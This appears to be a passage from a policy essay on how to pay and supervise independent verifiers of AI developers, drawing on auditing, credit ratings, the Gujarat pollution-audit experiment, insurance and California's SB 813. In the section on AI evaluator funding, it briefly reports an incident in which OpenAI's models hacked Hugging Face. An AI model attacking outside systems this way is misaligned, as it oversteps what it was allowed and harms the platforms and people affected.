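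*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* comes closer to what a regulatory market needs. After critical inspection reports, auditors issued more adverse opinions on clients' financial controls, and those opinions were warranted. Audit fees also rose, which is consistent with auditors doing more work. However, the improvement seems to have come from auditors correcting faulty procedures that inspectors had pointed out, so useful criticism may have mattered as much as fear of a penalty.

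The evidence is weakest for the largest auditors. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality*, Zhang and Gunny find that small auditors with seriously deficient inspection reports had clients with less reliable accounts. Among the large firms that the PCAOB inspects every year, the reports did not distinguish good auditors from bad ones. Regulators would also find these large firms the hardest to replace. Companies audited by the four biggest firms make up about 80% of the US stock market by value.

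Inspectors may also become lenient. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) examines an improvement at these four firms. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits they examined in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young, the rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years. The overall fall from 2024 to 2025 would occur by chance about once in 14,000 times. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget.

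The article suggests that the PCAOB or the SEC removed some findings, but presents this as speculation. The firms may instead have improved, and the records that could settle the question are confidential by law. An AI verifier would have similar reasons to wonder whether the next government would enforce its licence conditions, and the threat of enforcement deters less if it may lapse after an election.

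### Fining a verifier after a disaster

A regulator can fine a verifier, or victims can sue it. Bova and colleagues tested a penalty of 5 for verifiers that fail to prevent a disaster, alongside the usual payment of 1.2. The penalty eliminated low-quality checking for all but the lowest disaster risks, probably because it applies only after a disaster. If a verifier's clients are all unsafe and it catches none of them, its expected penalty is 3 when the disaster risk is 60%, but only 0.25 when the risk is 5%.

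The penalty also gives a verifier a reason to improve when its clients are always unsafe. With the vigilant payment alone, it has no such reason until the clients become conditional. With the penalty and a 60% disaster risk, the verifier's payoff is roughly −2.5 if it checks well and −3 if it checks poorly, so the industry can leave its worst state much sooner.

But both kinds of verifier lose money in that state, and in the simulation they can't leave the market. Bova and colleagues warn that if good verifiers risked large fines, probably none would take part.

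They also argue that penalties for verifiers could be much smaller than penalties for developers, because verifiers do not win the race. In the example, a developer with a safe rival gains 11 by being unsafe under a lenient verifier, while the verifier gains only 1 by checking poorly. This difference shrinks if the developer shares its gain with the verifier.

A simple extension shows how much wrongly placed fines matter. Suppose a poor verifier has a 10% chance of losing its payment and paying the fine, and a good one has a smaller chance *e*, because even good verifiers miss some failures. Making good checking more profitable requires a payment and fine that together exceed 1/(*d* − *e*) times the profit gap. Keeping good verifiers in business requires a payment of at least *d*/(*d* − *e*) times the gap. With a gap of 1, the minimum amounts are:

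| Good verifier's chance of a fine | Payment | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 9.00 |
| 2% | 1.25 | 11.25 |
| 5% | 2.00 | 18.00 |
| 8% | 5.00 | 45.00 |

Fines save the government a lot of money if they rarely fall on careful verifiers. But if courts or officials can hardly tell bad luck from negligence, the government has to raise its payment to verifiers as well as the fine.

### Verifiers that cannot pay

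The owners of a limited company can lose only what they have put into it. If Tarn has assets of $4 million, the government can collect only that much of an $8.8 million fine, so it must raise its payment from $1.2 million to $6 million to make up the difference. Tarn's owners can weaken the threat further by paying themselves the profits each year, or by setting up a separate company for each contract. A verifier that already expects one ruinous claim has little to lose from a second, so it may stop checking its other clients carefully.

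To avoid having to collect a penalty from a company with no money left, the government could require a bond. Tarn would deposit the $8.8 million before it checked Norwood's model and get it back after, say, five years if no missed failure had come to light.

The drawback of a bond is the cost of tying up the money. If Tarn borrows at 10% and the deposit earns 4%, the bond costs it about $2.6 million over five years, far more than the $0.2 million it would earn from careful work. A larger payment and a smaller bond would work better. With a payment of about $3.1 million and a bond of $6.9 million, a good verifier would just break even. But if it checked ten clients a year, it would have almost $350 million on deposit after five years, which is more than most new firms could raise.

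An insurer could post the bond for a fee. It would want to charge careless verifiers more, so it would have its own reason to examine Tarn's work. But if it charged every verifier the same fee, Tarn would pay nothing extra for being careless.

### What liability did to credit ratings

The Dodd-Frank Act is a test of what happens when checkers face more liability. Before the Act, rating agencies had usually defeated lawsuits by arguing that a rating was an opinion and so protected speech. Investors had to show that an agency knew a rating was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy. After July 2010, they only had to show that it had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the security properly. The Act also made it easier for the SEC to punish agencies.

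Dimitrov and colleagues compared corporate bond ratings before and after the change, using data from 2006 to 2012. After allowing for differences between companies and in the economy, they found that the odds of a speculative-grade rating rose by a factor of 1.19. The odds of a "false warning", which they define as a speculative-grade rating for a bond that does not default within a year, rose by a factor of 1.84. Investors also reacted less to downgrades. The average fall in bond prices after a downgrade shrank from 1.02% to 0.65%, and the fall in share prices shrank from 2.46% to 1.25%.

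Dimitrov and colleagues favour the explanation that the penalties discourage only ratings that are too high. Investors may sue an agency that gave a high rating to a company that then defaults, but hardly anyone sues over a low rating for a company that survives. Agencies can protect themselves by rating every company a little lower, and investors then learn less from each downgrade.

The rise in false warnings is weaker evidence than it looks, because most speculative-grade bonds survive any given year even when they are rated correctly, so the measure counts many reasonable ratings as mistakes. The smaller price reactions are stronger evidence, but the end of the 2008 financial crisis may explain some of the decline. Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam find in *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings* that prices reacted most strongly during the crisis,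 which falls in Dimitrov and colleagues' "before" period. However, Dimitrov and colleagues found no similar change around the 2001 recession.

Jankowitsch and colleagues treated the crisis as a separate period and compared the years after the Act with those before the crisis. Downgrades had become more informative for simple companies, whose bond prices now fell 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points more after a downgrade, but not for banks or for companies with many lines of business or locations. The researchers' explanation is that liability makes an agency investigate more only if investigating is cheap enough. This is discouraging for AI, because the most advanced models are among the hardest things to check.

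The effect on caution also varied. *The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields* (2018) finds that S&P's ratings of US state governments became higher and more stable after the Act. States almost never default, so agencies may have seen little legal risk in rating them highly. Where agencies did become more cautious, this may have hurt the companies they rated. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) finds that companies with low ratings cut their borrowing and investment more than similar companies without ratings.

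An AI verifier could become too cautious in the same way. Suppose failing Norwood's model costs Tarn $5 million in lost business, while passing a dangerous model gives Tarn a 10% chance of having to pay $1 billion in damages. If Tarn could pay that much, it would lose less on average by failing any model it thought had more than a 5% chance of being dangerous. At that threshold, up to 19 in 20 of the models it failed could be safe. With damages of $100 million, the threshold would be 50%.

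Such caution would be sensible for a model that might help terrorists start a pandemic, but very wasteful for ordinary faults. But Norwood can choose another verifier, which pushes Tarn towards leniency. There is no reason to expect the two pressures to cancel out, especially since a small verifier can't pay $1 billion.

The Act also shows that the government may have to withdraw a penalty when an industry depends on the firms facing it. One section made rating agencies liable as experts if an official filing for a new security included their ratings. The agencies refused to let anyone include them, the market for asset-backed securities (bonds backed by pools of loans) froze, and the SEC suspended the rule for that market. If AI verifiers faced liability they thought they could not survive, they might also refuse to certify, and the government would have to choose between stopping releases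 and withdrawing the threat.

Inspection seems to have worked better with auditors than liability did with rating agencies, though these are different industries. Inspectors can criticize careless work before it harms anyone. *Do PCAOB Inspections Change the Effect of Litigation Risk on Audit Quality?* also supports the view that auditors now worry more about regulators and less about lawsuits.

### When a good name is worth protecting

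Clients and users can punish a verifier by no longer trusting its certificates, without having to prove anything in court. As with rating agencies, this threat encourages careful checking only if missed failures become public and the verifier's future profits are large enough to be worth protecting. The threat also works only if somebody wants accurate certificates.

That last condition may fail when the law requires certification. Jankowitsch and colleagues describe how borrowers will pay for a high credit rating, even one that contains no information, if rules reward investors for holding highly rated bonds. After Dodd-Frank, ratings improved mainly for bonds that were little owned by mutual funds and insurers, which still had to follow rules based on ratings. If certification were compulsory for AI, Norwood could release its model with a certificate from Tarn that nobody trusted, as long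 as Tarn had a licence.

Verifiers can also protect their reputation by looking strict instead of being accurate. Dimitrov and colleagues found that false warnings increased most where S&P and Moody's faced little competition from Fitch and so had the most future income to protect. In those industries, the odds of a false warning rose by a factor of 8.21. This result suggests that a strong concern for reputation can distort ratings, as well as the weak concern that Becker and Milbourn had blamed for worse ratings.

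### Users who trust only good regulators

In *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), Alalawi, Bova and colleagues model a market of 100 users, 100 developers and 100 regulators, which could be private auditors. Users can punish poor regulation. A regulator earns 4 whenever a user adopts an AI system. If users can't tell which regulators are careful, a careless one earns the same 4 and avoids the cost of regulating, so in the long run none regulates properly. Harsher punishment of developers doesn't help, because no regulator would impose it.

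Alalawi and colleagues then let users see each regulator's reputation and adopt AI only when that reputation is good. If all users do this and developers are safe, a careful regulator earns 4 minus its costs and a careless one earns nothing. With a cost of 0.5, the careful regulator earns 3.5, and the market can reach a stable state of careful regulation, safe development and trust. With a cost of 5, the careful regulator loses 1, and that state is no longer stable. *Media and responsible AI governance* finds a similar limit when users learn about regulators from accurate reporters rather than a public record.

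Discerning users could keep verifiers from becoming complacent under the vigilant incentive. In Alalawi and colleagues' model, a verifier that stopped checking would lose its users at once, even if no failure had occurred.

But this works only because users learn how careful a regulator is for free and before anything goes wrong. To bring real markets closer to this, Alalawi and colleagues suggest a public register that links each model to its evaluations. Regulators could also publish their planned tests in advance and explain any changes. This would expose a verifier that dropped its expensive tests, but users would still need experts to tell them whether the plan was good.

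Users' distrust would also affect an AI verifier only indirectly. Norwood pays Tarn, so users would have to avoid Norwood's model until Norwood decided a better verifier was worth hiring. They may not bother if the model is useful enough. In Alalawi and colleagues' model, when even unsafe AI is assumed to benefit its users, users who can't judge regulators adopt it anyway. If users insist on good regulation and it is too expensive to provide, they use less AI than before and miss out on those benefits.

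Experiments in which AI models play users, developers and regulators have given inconsistent results. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* used GPT-4o and Mistral Large, two models that are now old. In single games, making users' trust conditional on the regulator's reputation increased trust and compliance among the GPT-4o players, but led to distrust and unsafe development among the Mistral players, even when regulation was cheap. Over ten rounds, the Mistral players mostly cooperated, while the GPT-4o developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so. Because changing the model can reverse the result, these games are weak evidence of how people or companies would behave.

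Users can also trust too much. *Trust or Check?* (2026) treats trust as checking less often. In its model, if users trust AI companies completely, the companies learn to shift more and more risk onto them. Users therefore need to keep checking occasionally, even after a long run of good experience. Likewise, if nobody checks a verifier with a spotless record, it could take advantage of that trust to save money.

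Users' vigilance offers the least protection against the gravest dangers. In Alalawi and colleagues' model, an unsafe system harms its user, who therefore has a reason to care about regulation. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice fits this description. But an AI system that helps a terrorist make a biological weapon may serve its other users well, and the people it endangers may never have used it.

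## Who chooses and who pays the verifier

Licence reviews, fines and reputation work only if they outweigh what a verifier loses by displeasing its client, the developer. A government could instead reduce that loss by limiting the developer's power over the verifier. The developer usually both selects the verifier and pays its fee. A reform can remove one of these powers and leave the other, and the results differ considerably depending on which it removes.

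### Selecting without paying, and paying without selecting

Suppose a public fund pays Tarn a fixed fee to check Norwood's model, but Norwood still chooses its verifier. Norwood can no longer save money by hiring a cheaper, less thorough firm. But Tarn loses the work if Norwood goes elsewhere, so a failing report still costs Tarn the $5 million in future business from the earlier illustration.

Suppose the government selects Tarn and Norwood pays. If the law fixes the fee and Norwood must pay it before the work starts, Norwood can hardly use it to reward leniency. If the two can negotiate, Norwood could offer more for a favorable report. Tarn could also demand more, because Norwood cannot choose another verifier. Who selects the verifier therefore matters more than who pays, as long as the fee is fixed.

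If Norwood has neither power, Tarn loses no business by reporting honestly, so it has no financial reason to hide a fault it has found, apart from bribes or side contracts. But independence gives a verifier little reason to look for faults. Tarn still saves $1 million by skipping the thorough check, and in the same illustration, the penalty needed to prevent this falls only from $300 million to $200 million.

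Independence and the vigilant incentive therefore complement each other. In Bova and colleagues' model, a payment of 1.2 is enough partly because developers cannot choose a verifier and pay it extra for leniency.

### The original audit market in Gujarat

The best evidence on removing both powers comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollution in the plant's smoke and waste water, and report the readings to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

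The court had anticipated some conflicts of interest. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The Board could decertify a firm that filed false reports. If a plant filed no report, the Board could close it or cut off its water and electricity.

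These safeguards did not work. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, but plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, and some auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200. Many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported. The Board considered the audits useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry went to court to have the requirement abolished because the Board was not following up on the reports.

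### The experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year trial of a different system, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the Board in 2009 and 2010. The trial covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 in the old one.

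The new system differed in four ways:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
- **Central payment.** A common pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid auditors a flat fee of about $900 per plant. This covered the average cost of an audit and left a small profit.
- **Back-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the probability but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
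- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at plants in the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. Duflo and colleagues could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' findings in both groups.

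### Effects on reports and on pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particles in smoke. According to the back-checks, 59% exceeded it. Auditors had a habit of reporting readings just under the limit, which were less likely to attract attention than very low ones. The table gives the share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit:

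| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. It also removed nearly 70% of the gap between the average pollution level auditors reported and the level the colleges measured.

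Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked in both systems at once. These firms reported higher pollution at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one, so the new system did not simply attract more honest auditors. The difference also suggests that the extra income did not make auditors more honest in general, since they could have spent it on better work at all their plants.

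About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at plants in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system, mostly because of cleaner waste water. This result is less secure than the one on reporting, because a few extremely dirty plants in the old system contribute a lot to it. Limiting the influence of the most extreme readings cuts the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

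The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. In over 70% of cases where the Board's own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, the Board threatened to close the plant or cut off its power. It did so in less than 10% of cases where readings were less than 1.5 times the limit. Plants in Gujarat behaved somewhat like the conditional developers in Bova and colleagues' model, except that they responded to the likely penalty as well as to the quality of the audit. Better checking would do little for AI safety if the government ignored the results.

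Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution and the cost of reducing it.

### Which change did the work

All the plants in the new system got assigned auditors, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these changes. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of them would have worked alone. Plants could still have shopped for a lenient auditor if payment had been central but auditors had not been assigned. Without back-checks, auditors could have taken the higher pay and kept inventing readings.

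The old system already had compulsory rotation and the threat of decertification, yet auditors still misreported on a large scale, which suggests that weaker reforms may not be enough. Rotation does not help much if the client chooses the next auditor, because a firm known to be strict will struggle to find new clients.

Pay for accuracy began a year after the other changes, so its effect is easier to isolate, though not by random comparison. Pollution reported under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the pay began at the start of the second. Reports from the old system showed no jump at that point. This is fairly good evidence that the pay mattered, but something else could have changed at the same time.

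Auditors seem to have been responding to more than the accuracy pay. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about $520 more per plant than not taking the measurements, a rare estimate of a profit gap from a real market. An auditor that fell from the most accurate half to the least accurate quarter lost only $350 per audit, so it would still have saved money by skipping the work. Auditors may have feared losing their certification or their place in the new system, or may have been reluctant to lie once nobody was pressing them to. Either would be encouraging for AI, because payments calculated for purely selfish verifiers could then be higher than necessary.

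### Why pollution is easier to check than AI

The colleges could repeat an auditor's measurement at the same chimney, with the same equipment, within days. Collecting and analysing the samples for a whole audit cost about $400, and the result was a number that could be compared with a known legal limit. A back-check of an AI model could cost millions, and two competent verifiers might disagree about what they had found. They might also miss the same failure because they share a blind spot, a problem that repeated air sampling does not have.

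The market was also larger, with 34 to 42 audit firms working there each year, so the researchers could assign them at random without running out. If only three verifiers can examine advanced AI models, random assignment would soon give each developer a verifier it already knows. An assigned verifier would also need time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better in complex settings such as financial auditing, and the same probably applies to AI. But longer assignments also give the verifier's and developer's staff more time to become friends or discuss jobs.

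Assignment also does not force anyone to take part. In both systems, roughly three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that under the old system these often included the dirtiest plants. In a voluntary AI scheme, a reckless developer could avoid an independent verifier by not joining.

Two years may have been too short for plants to find ways around the new system. Duflo and colleagues note that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. They consider their results valid for this reform in Gujarat, but possibly not for other industries. Still, the experiment shows that misreporting by paid auditors is not inevitable, because the same audit firms reported differently under different rules.

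### How AI evaluators are funded now

AI evaluation organizations get most of their money from philanthropy and from the developers they assess, according to Brundage and colleagues. The evaluator METR has not accepted money from AI companies. It relies on donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

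METR has also tightened its rules on donations and now refuses them from employees of frontier AI companies. Its founder had earlier written in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR would accept donations from developers' employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

METR still uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models. In 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reports that the researchers used an estimated $400,000 in OpenAI credits and warned that doing so could weaken the investigation. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that OpenAI provided the credits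 for free and that the investigators used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

The free credits were worth less than 1% of what METR had just raised, so METR or a public fund could easily have paid for them. Reliance on OpenAI's model is harder to fix with money. A related model may overlook the same things as the one under investigation, but switching to a competitor's model gives that competitor a part in judging its rival.

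METR also depends on developers for access. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how needing good relations with companies affected its work. METR offered them a "silent exit option", presumably a way to withdraw without publicity, and set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions but wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to assessors and to the public.

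Norwood would have similar power over a verifier that the government selected and paid. Tarn would not fear losing a contract, but it would still need Norwood's staff to answer questions and set up tests, whereas an auditor in Gujarat could sample a chimney without much help. A law that gives AI verifiers an independent income should therefore also give them a right to see what they need.

### A levy and a common fund

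Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a system for AI similar to Gujarat's. Developers would pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. By Koivula and Tlaie's spending figures, a top company would pay between $10 million and $50 million, which they compare with what large listed companies pay their financial auditors.

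An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications for assessors, approve methods, and move assessors to a different company after a set period. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference.

A levy of this size could pay for ordinary checks, but it might not cover a vigilant incentive. A company at the lower end of the range would contribute $10 million, while Tarn's payment had to exceed $20 million at a discovery rate of 5%. The fund would also have to pay for the frequent back-checks needed to keep that payment down.

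The fund prevents a single developer from rewarding a lenient assessor, but developers as a group might still want lenient assessors. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, could convene the first members and provide the initial funding. If contributions stayed voluntary, developers that disliked the results could reduce them or leave. A compulsory levy would remove this threat. But each developer would also like its rivals to face strict checks, and with only a few large contributors, it is hard to predict which interest would prevail.

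### Appointment by government

A government could collect the levy and appoint a private verifier for each developer. This would keep the expertise in private firms, one of the main reasons for creating a regulatory market. Appointing verifiers at random, as in Gujarat, would stop officials from sending a favoured developer to a lenient verifier.

The drawback is that verifiers would no longer compete for clients, so they would have less reason to develop better and cheaper tests. A government could preserve some competition by giving more work to verifiers that do well in back-checks. Tarn would then gain clients by being accurate rather than by pleasing Norwood, as long as the score did not become a hidden bounty.

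ARI, a US advocacy group, would rely less on private firms. Its plan would have the government examine each covered developer from the start, by testing models and inspecting safety practices. A private verification market might supplement this later. Developers could not shop for a lenient examiner, but the government would need to hire the experts that Clark and Hadfield doubt it can attract.

Neither version protects against government leniency, such as the FAA's towards Boeing. A government that wants its country's AI companies to stay ahead, or that buys their products, might also prefer not to hear about problems. Back-checks would help less if the same officials chose the back-checkers.

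### A supervised industry body

*AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes an industry-run body supervised by the government. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 US securities brokers, all of which have to belong. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. The SEC can reject its rules and requires most of its directors to be independent of the industry.

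For AI, Thomas proposes making the Frontier Model Forum the industry body. Congress would create a supervising agency and require the largest developers to join the Forum. Each member would have a seat on the board beside independent directors, and developers' safety staff could help write the audit rules. The Forum could pay market salaries, audit developers itself or keep outside auditors, and suspend a model that a developer released without the required tests.

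No developer could choose its own examiner in this system, but developers together would fund the body and help write its rules. They would share an interest in rules that cost them little. Thomas expects perhaps a dozen members, all of them powerful, so their influence would be a greater danger than in finance. He would counter it with strong independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and a supervising agency willing to intervene. He also thinks the agency could watch a dozen companies more closely than the SEC can watch thousands of brokers.

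Thomas criticizes regulatory markets for duplicating work, because a government can verify the verifiers' results only by developing and running its own tests. This is partly right, but the government does not have to repeat everything; in Gujarat, the colleges repeated only a fifth of the readings. An industry body would also need outside checks, unless the public trusted developers to supervise one another.

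### Why an insurer would want to find faults

Funds, governments and industry bodies can pay for careful checking, but unlike an insurer, they don't necessarily lose money when a check is poor. AI Frontiers therefore proposes compulsory liability insurance as an alternative to verifiers that developers hire themselves. Developers would need an insurer willing to pay for harm their systems cause, and the insurer would want to know how dangerous those systems are before setting a price.

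Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous fault, and each fault has a 5% chance of causing a $500 million claim. The insurer then expects to pay $2.5 million per model. If a thorough check costs an extra $1 million and always finds the fault in time to fix it, ordering the check saves the insurer an expected $1.5 million per model. The insurer would choose Tarn for its accuracy and replace it if it missed too many faults. The insurer would also have some reason to avoid false alarms, because it earns nothing from safe developers it turns away.

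Norwood could still choose its insurer. This would do less harm than choosing its verifier, because an insurer that attracted clients by being lenient would have to pay for the resulting accidents. The exception is an insurer with little capital, which could collect premiums for years and then go bankrupt after the first disaster. Regulators already require insurers to hold reserves for this reason, but they would need to know how large the reserves for AI should be.

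An insurer may have a stronger reason to reduce risk than the companies it insures. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the houses next door. The owner doesn't benefit from protecting the neighbours, but an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood does. US fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes still influence building law. Car insurers later paid for crash tests that have shaped vehicle design for decades, as CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) describes.

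Developers could also insure one another. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that if developers shared liability for each other's catastrophes, they would have reason to monitor and cooperate with each other. They might set up a mutual insurance fund, as many of the largest US law firms have done. Koivula and Tlaie describe an old industrial precedent, in which a fatal boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to found an association that both inspected and insured steam boilers. The association grew into the first TÜV, but by the time of the Brumadinho disaster, TÜV SÜD was selling inspections to the dam's owner.

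All of these schemes depend on liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that insurance alone will probably not make companies bear the costs they cause. If the law does not hold Norwood responsible for some kind of harm, its liability insurer will not have to pay for that harm and has no reason to look for faults that could cause it. Ball's safe harbour, for example, would remove much of an insurer's reason to test whether strangers could misuse Norwood's model.

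### Catastrophes that no insurer can pay for

An insurer has a financial reason to prevent only the losses it would cover. Suppose a fault has one chance in a thousand of causing $100 billion in damage, and the policy pays at most $500 million. The expected harm is $100 million, so public safety would justify spending up to $100 million to prevent it. But the insurer's expected loss is only $500,000, so it would lose money by paying for a $1 million check.

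A limit of $500 million would be generous by current standards. CSIS reports that specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer and that OpenAI's coverage reportedly stops at about $300 million. According to Thomas, even the nuclear industry, with decades of experience, has only $500 million in private cover per policy. The US government provides a further tier above that. Thomas also notes that a government agency and an industry body monitor nuclear plants, so insurers do not have to monitor them alone.

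Trout (2024) would have the government cover AI disasters directly. Developers of models above a certain level of computing power would have to join, and the government would charge each one according to its risk. This could give developers a reason to prevent losses far too large for private insurers to cover. But the government would have to judge each developer's risk, so it would still need reliable verifiers. Trout also accepts that no government could pay for an existential catastrophe.

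Catastrophe bonds, which AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* discusses, are another possible source of money. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, and the developer pays them regular interest, but they lose the money if a defined disaster happens. Governments could require developers to issue such bonds as a condition of a licence. Because the money is set aside in advance, investors cannot avoid the loss by going bankrupt. They would have good reason to seek accurate information about the developer, but again only up to the value of the bond.

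### Missing data and the insurers' retreat

Insurers normally set prices by studying past losses. CSIS applies nine standard criteria for insurable risks and finds that generative AI fails three of them outright. Nobody can say how often losses will occur or how large the worst one could be, and insurers cannot see how their customers use and control AI. Insurers also normally rely on most of their customers not having an accident in the same year, but a fault in one widely used AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once.

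Better information would help insurers price AI risk, and CSIS sensibly recommends a national database of AI incidents and licensed independent verifiers. But this means insurers cannot simply replace a verification market, because they need reliable verifiers before they can price the risk, and their money is supposed to make verifiers reliable. They could start with small policies and learn from claims, but they would learn little about catastrophes that have never happened.

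Cyber insurance suggests that learning would be slow. CSIS estimates that this market took about 20 years to mature, and says that insurers never developed good ways to verify their customers' security. Thomas writes that insurers have reduced customers' risk in recent years mainly by insisting on basic precautions, such as installing software updates promptly. Such requirements may be enough to correct the worst practices, but finding a hidden danger in a frontier model takes much more.

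Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risk altogether. In 2026, more than 60 US insurers asked to exclude AI from upcoming policies, and state regulators approved over 80% of requests for such exclusions, according to CSIS. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought to limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents. Another insurer, Mosaic, said AI is too much of a "black box", according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

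Most of these exclusions concern businesses that use AI, so they do not prove that nobody would insure a developer. There are also signs of a market. Munich Re insures an AI tool for screening mortgages after evaluating it, and underwriters at Beazley ask customers how they govern AI before offering cover. This is roughly what supporters of compulsory insurance hope insurers will do, but on a small scale and for ordinary risks. If a government required developers to buy large policies now, it might have to provide the cover itself or stop them from operating.

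### Why there is no agreed payment model

Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, because it rewards accuracy more than client satisfaction. They also mention levies, a mix of funding sources, and payment by business customers in high-stakes industries. Customers would want to know whether a model works safely for them, but would have less reason to pay for checks on dangers to other people. Customers could also wait for someone else to pay, much as investors once shared credit ratings.

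They nevertheless recommend no single model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work and the best choice for frontier AI remains unclear. This caution is reasonable on the question of who pays, but it is a less persuasive reason to let developers keep choosing their verifiers, since the evidence from Gujarat, New York's garages and Brumadinho points to the danger of doing so.

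More evidence will be hard to get because there are too few frontier developers for a trial like that of Duflo and colleagues, which compared two groups of more than 200 plants each. A government could instead randomize within each developer. For example, it might let Norwood choose the verifier for some tests, assign one for others, and plant the same faults in both sets. This would show whether assigned verifiers find and report more faults. It would not show whether assigning verifiers makes developers safer, because Norwood would be subject to both systems at once.

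## What current AI verification laws and bills reward

In 2026, California, Illinois and the White House all introduced schemes for outside checks on AI developers. Each scheme lets the developer choose and pay its verifier. None of them pays a verifier for catching a failure, as a bounty would, or takes back its pay for missing one, as the vigilant incentive would. The schemes differ mainly in what a developer gains from a good report and how likely the government is to learn that the report was wrong.

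| | California (SB 813 and AB 1405) | Illinois (SB 315) | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the verifier | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer, which must have an audit every year | The developer |
| Who pays | The developer, at market rates | The developer | The developer |
| What a pass brings | Evidence of care in a lawsuit | Compliance with the law and a favourable public summary | A kept promise |
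| What happens to a verifier that misses a failure | It may lose its state designation | No specific penalty | No specific penalty |
| Who checks the verifier | A state agency, mostly through paperwork and complaints | Nobody directly, though officials and the public see its reports | A committee of the developer's own board |

### California's voluntary scheme

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). SB 813 creates a state designation for expert verifiers, the IVOs that Fathom had proposed, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

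The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set the requirements for designation. The law does not require any developer to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. The audits it defines examine only the controls, processes and systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. An earlier version, described in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813*, also covered assessments of a model against an "advanced safety standard".

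SB 813 lets Norwood, the developer, pay Tarn, the verifier, "reasonable market rates", but the payment cannot depend on the assessment's results. This rules out both a bonus for a pass and a bounty from Norwood for each fault found. The bill does not address the larger reward, which is next year's contract.

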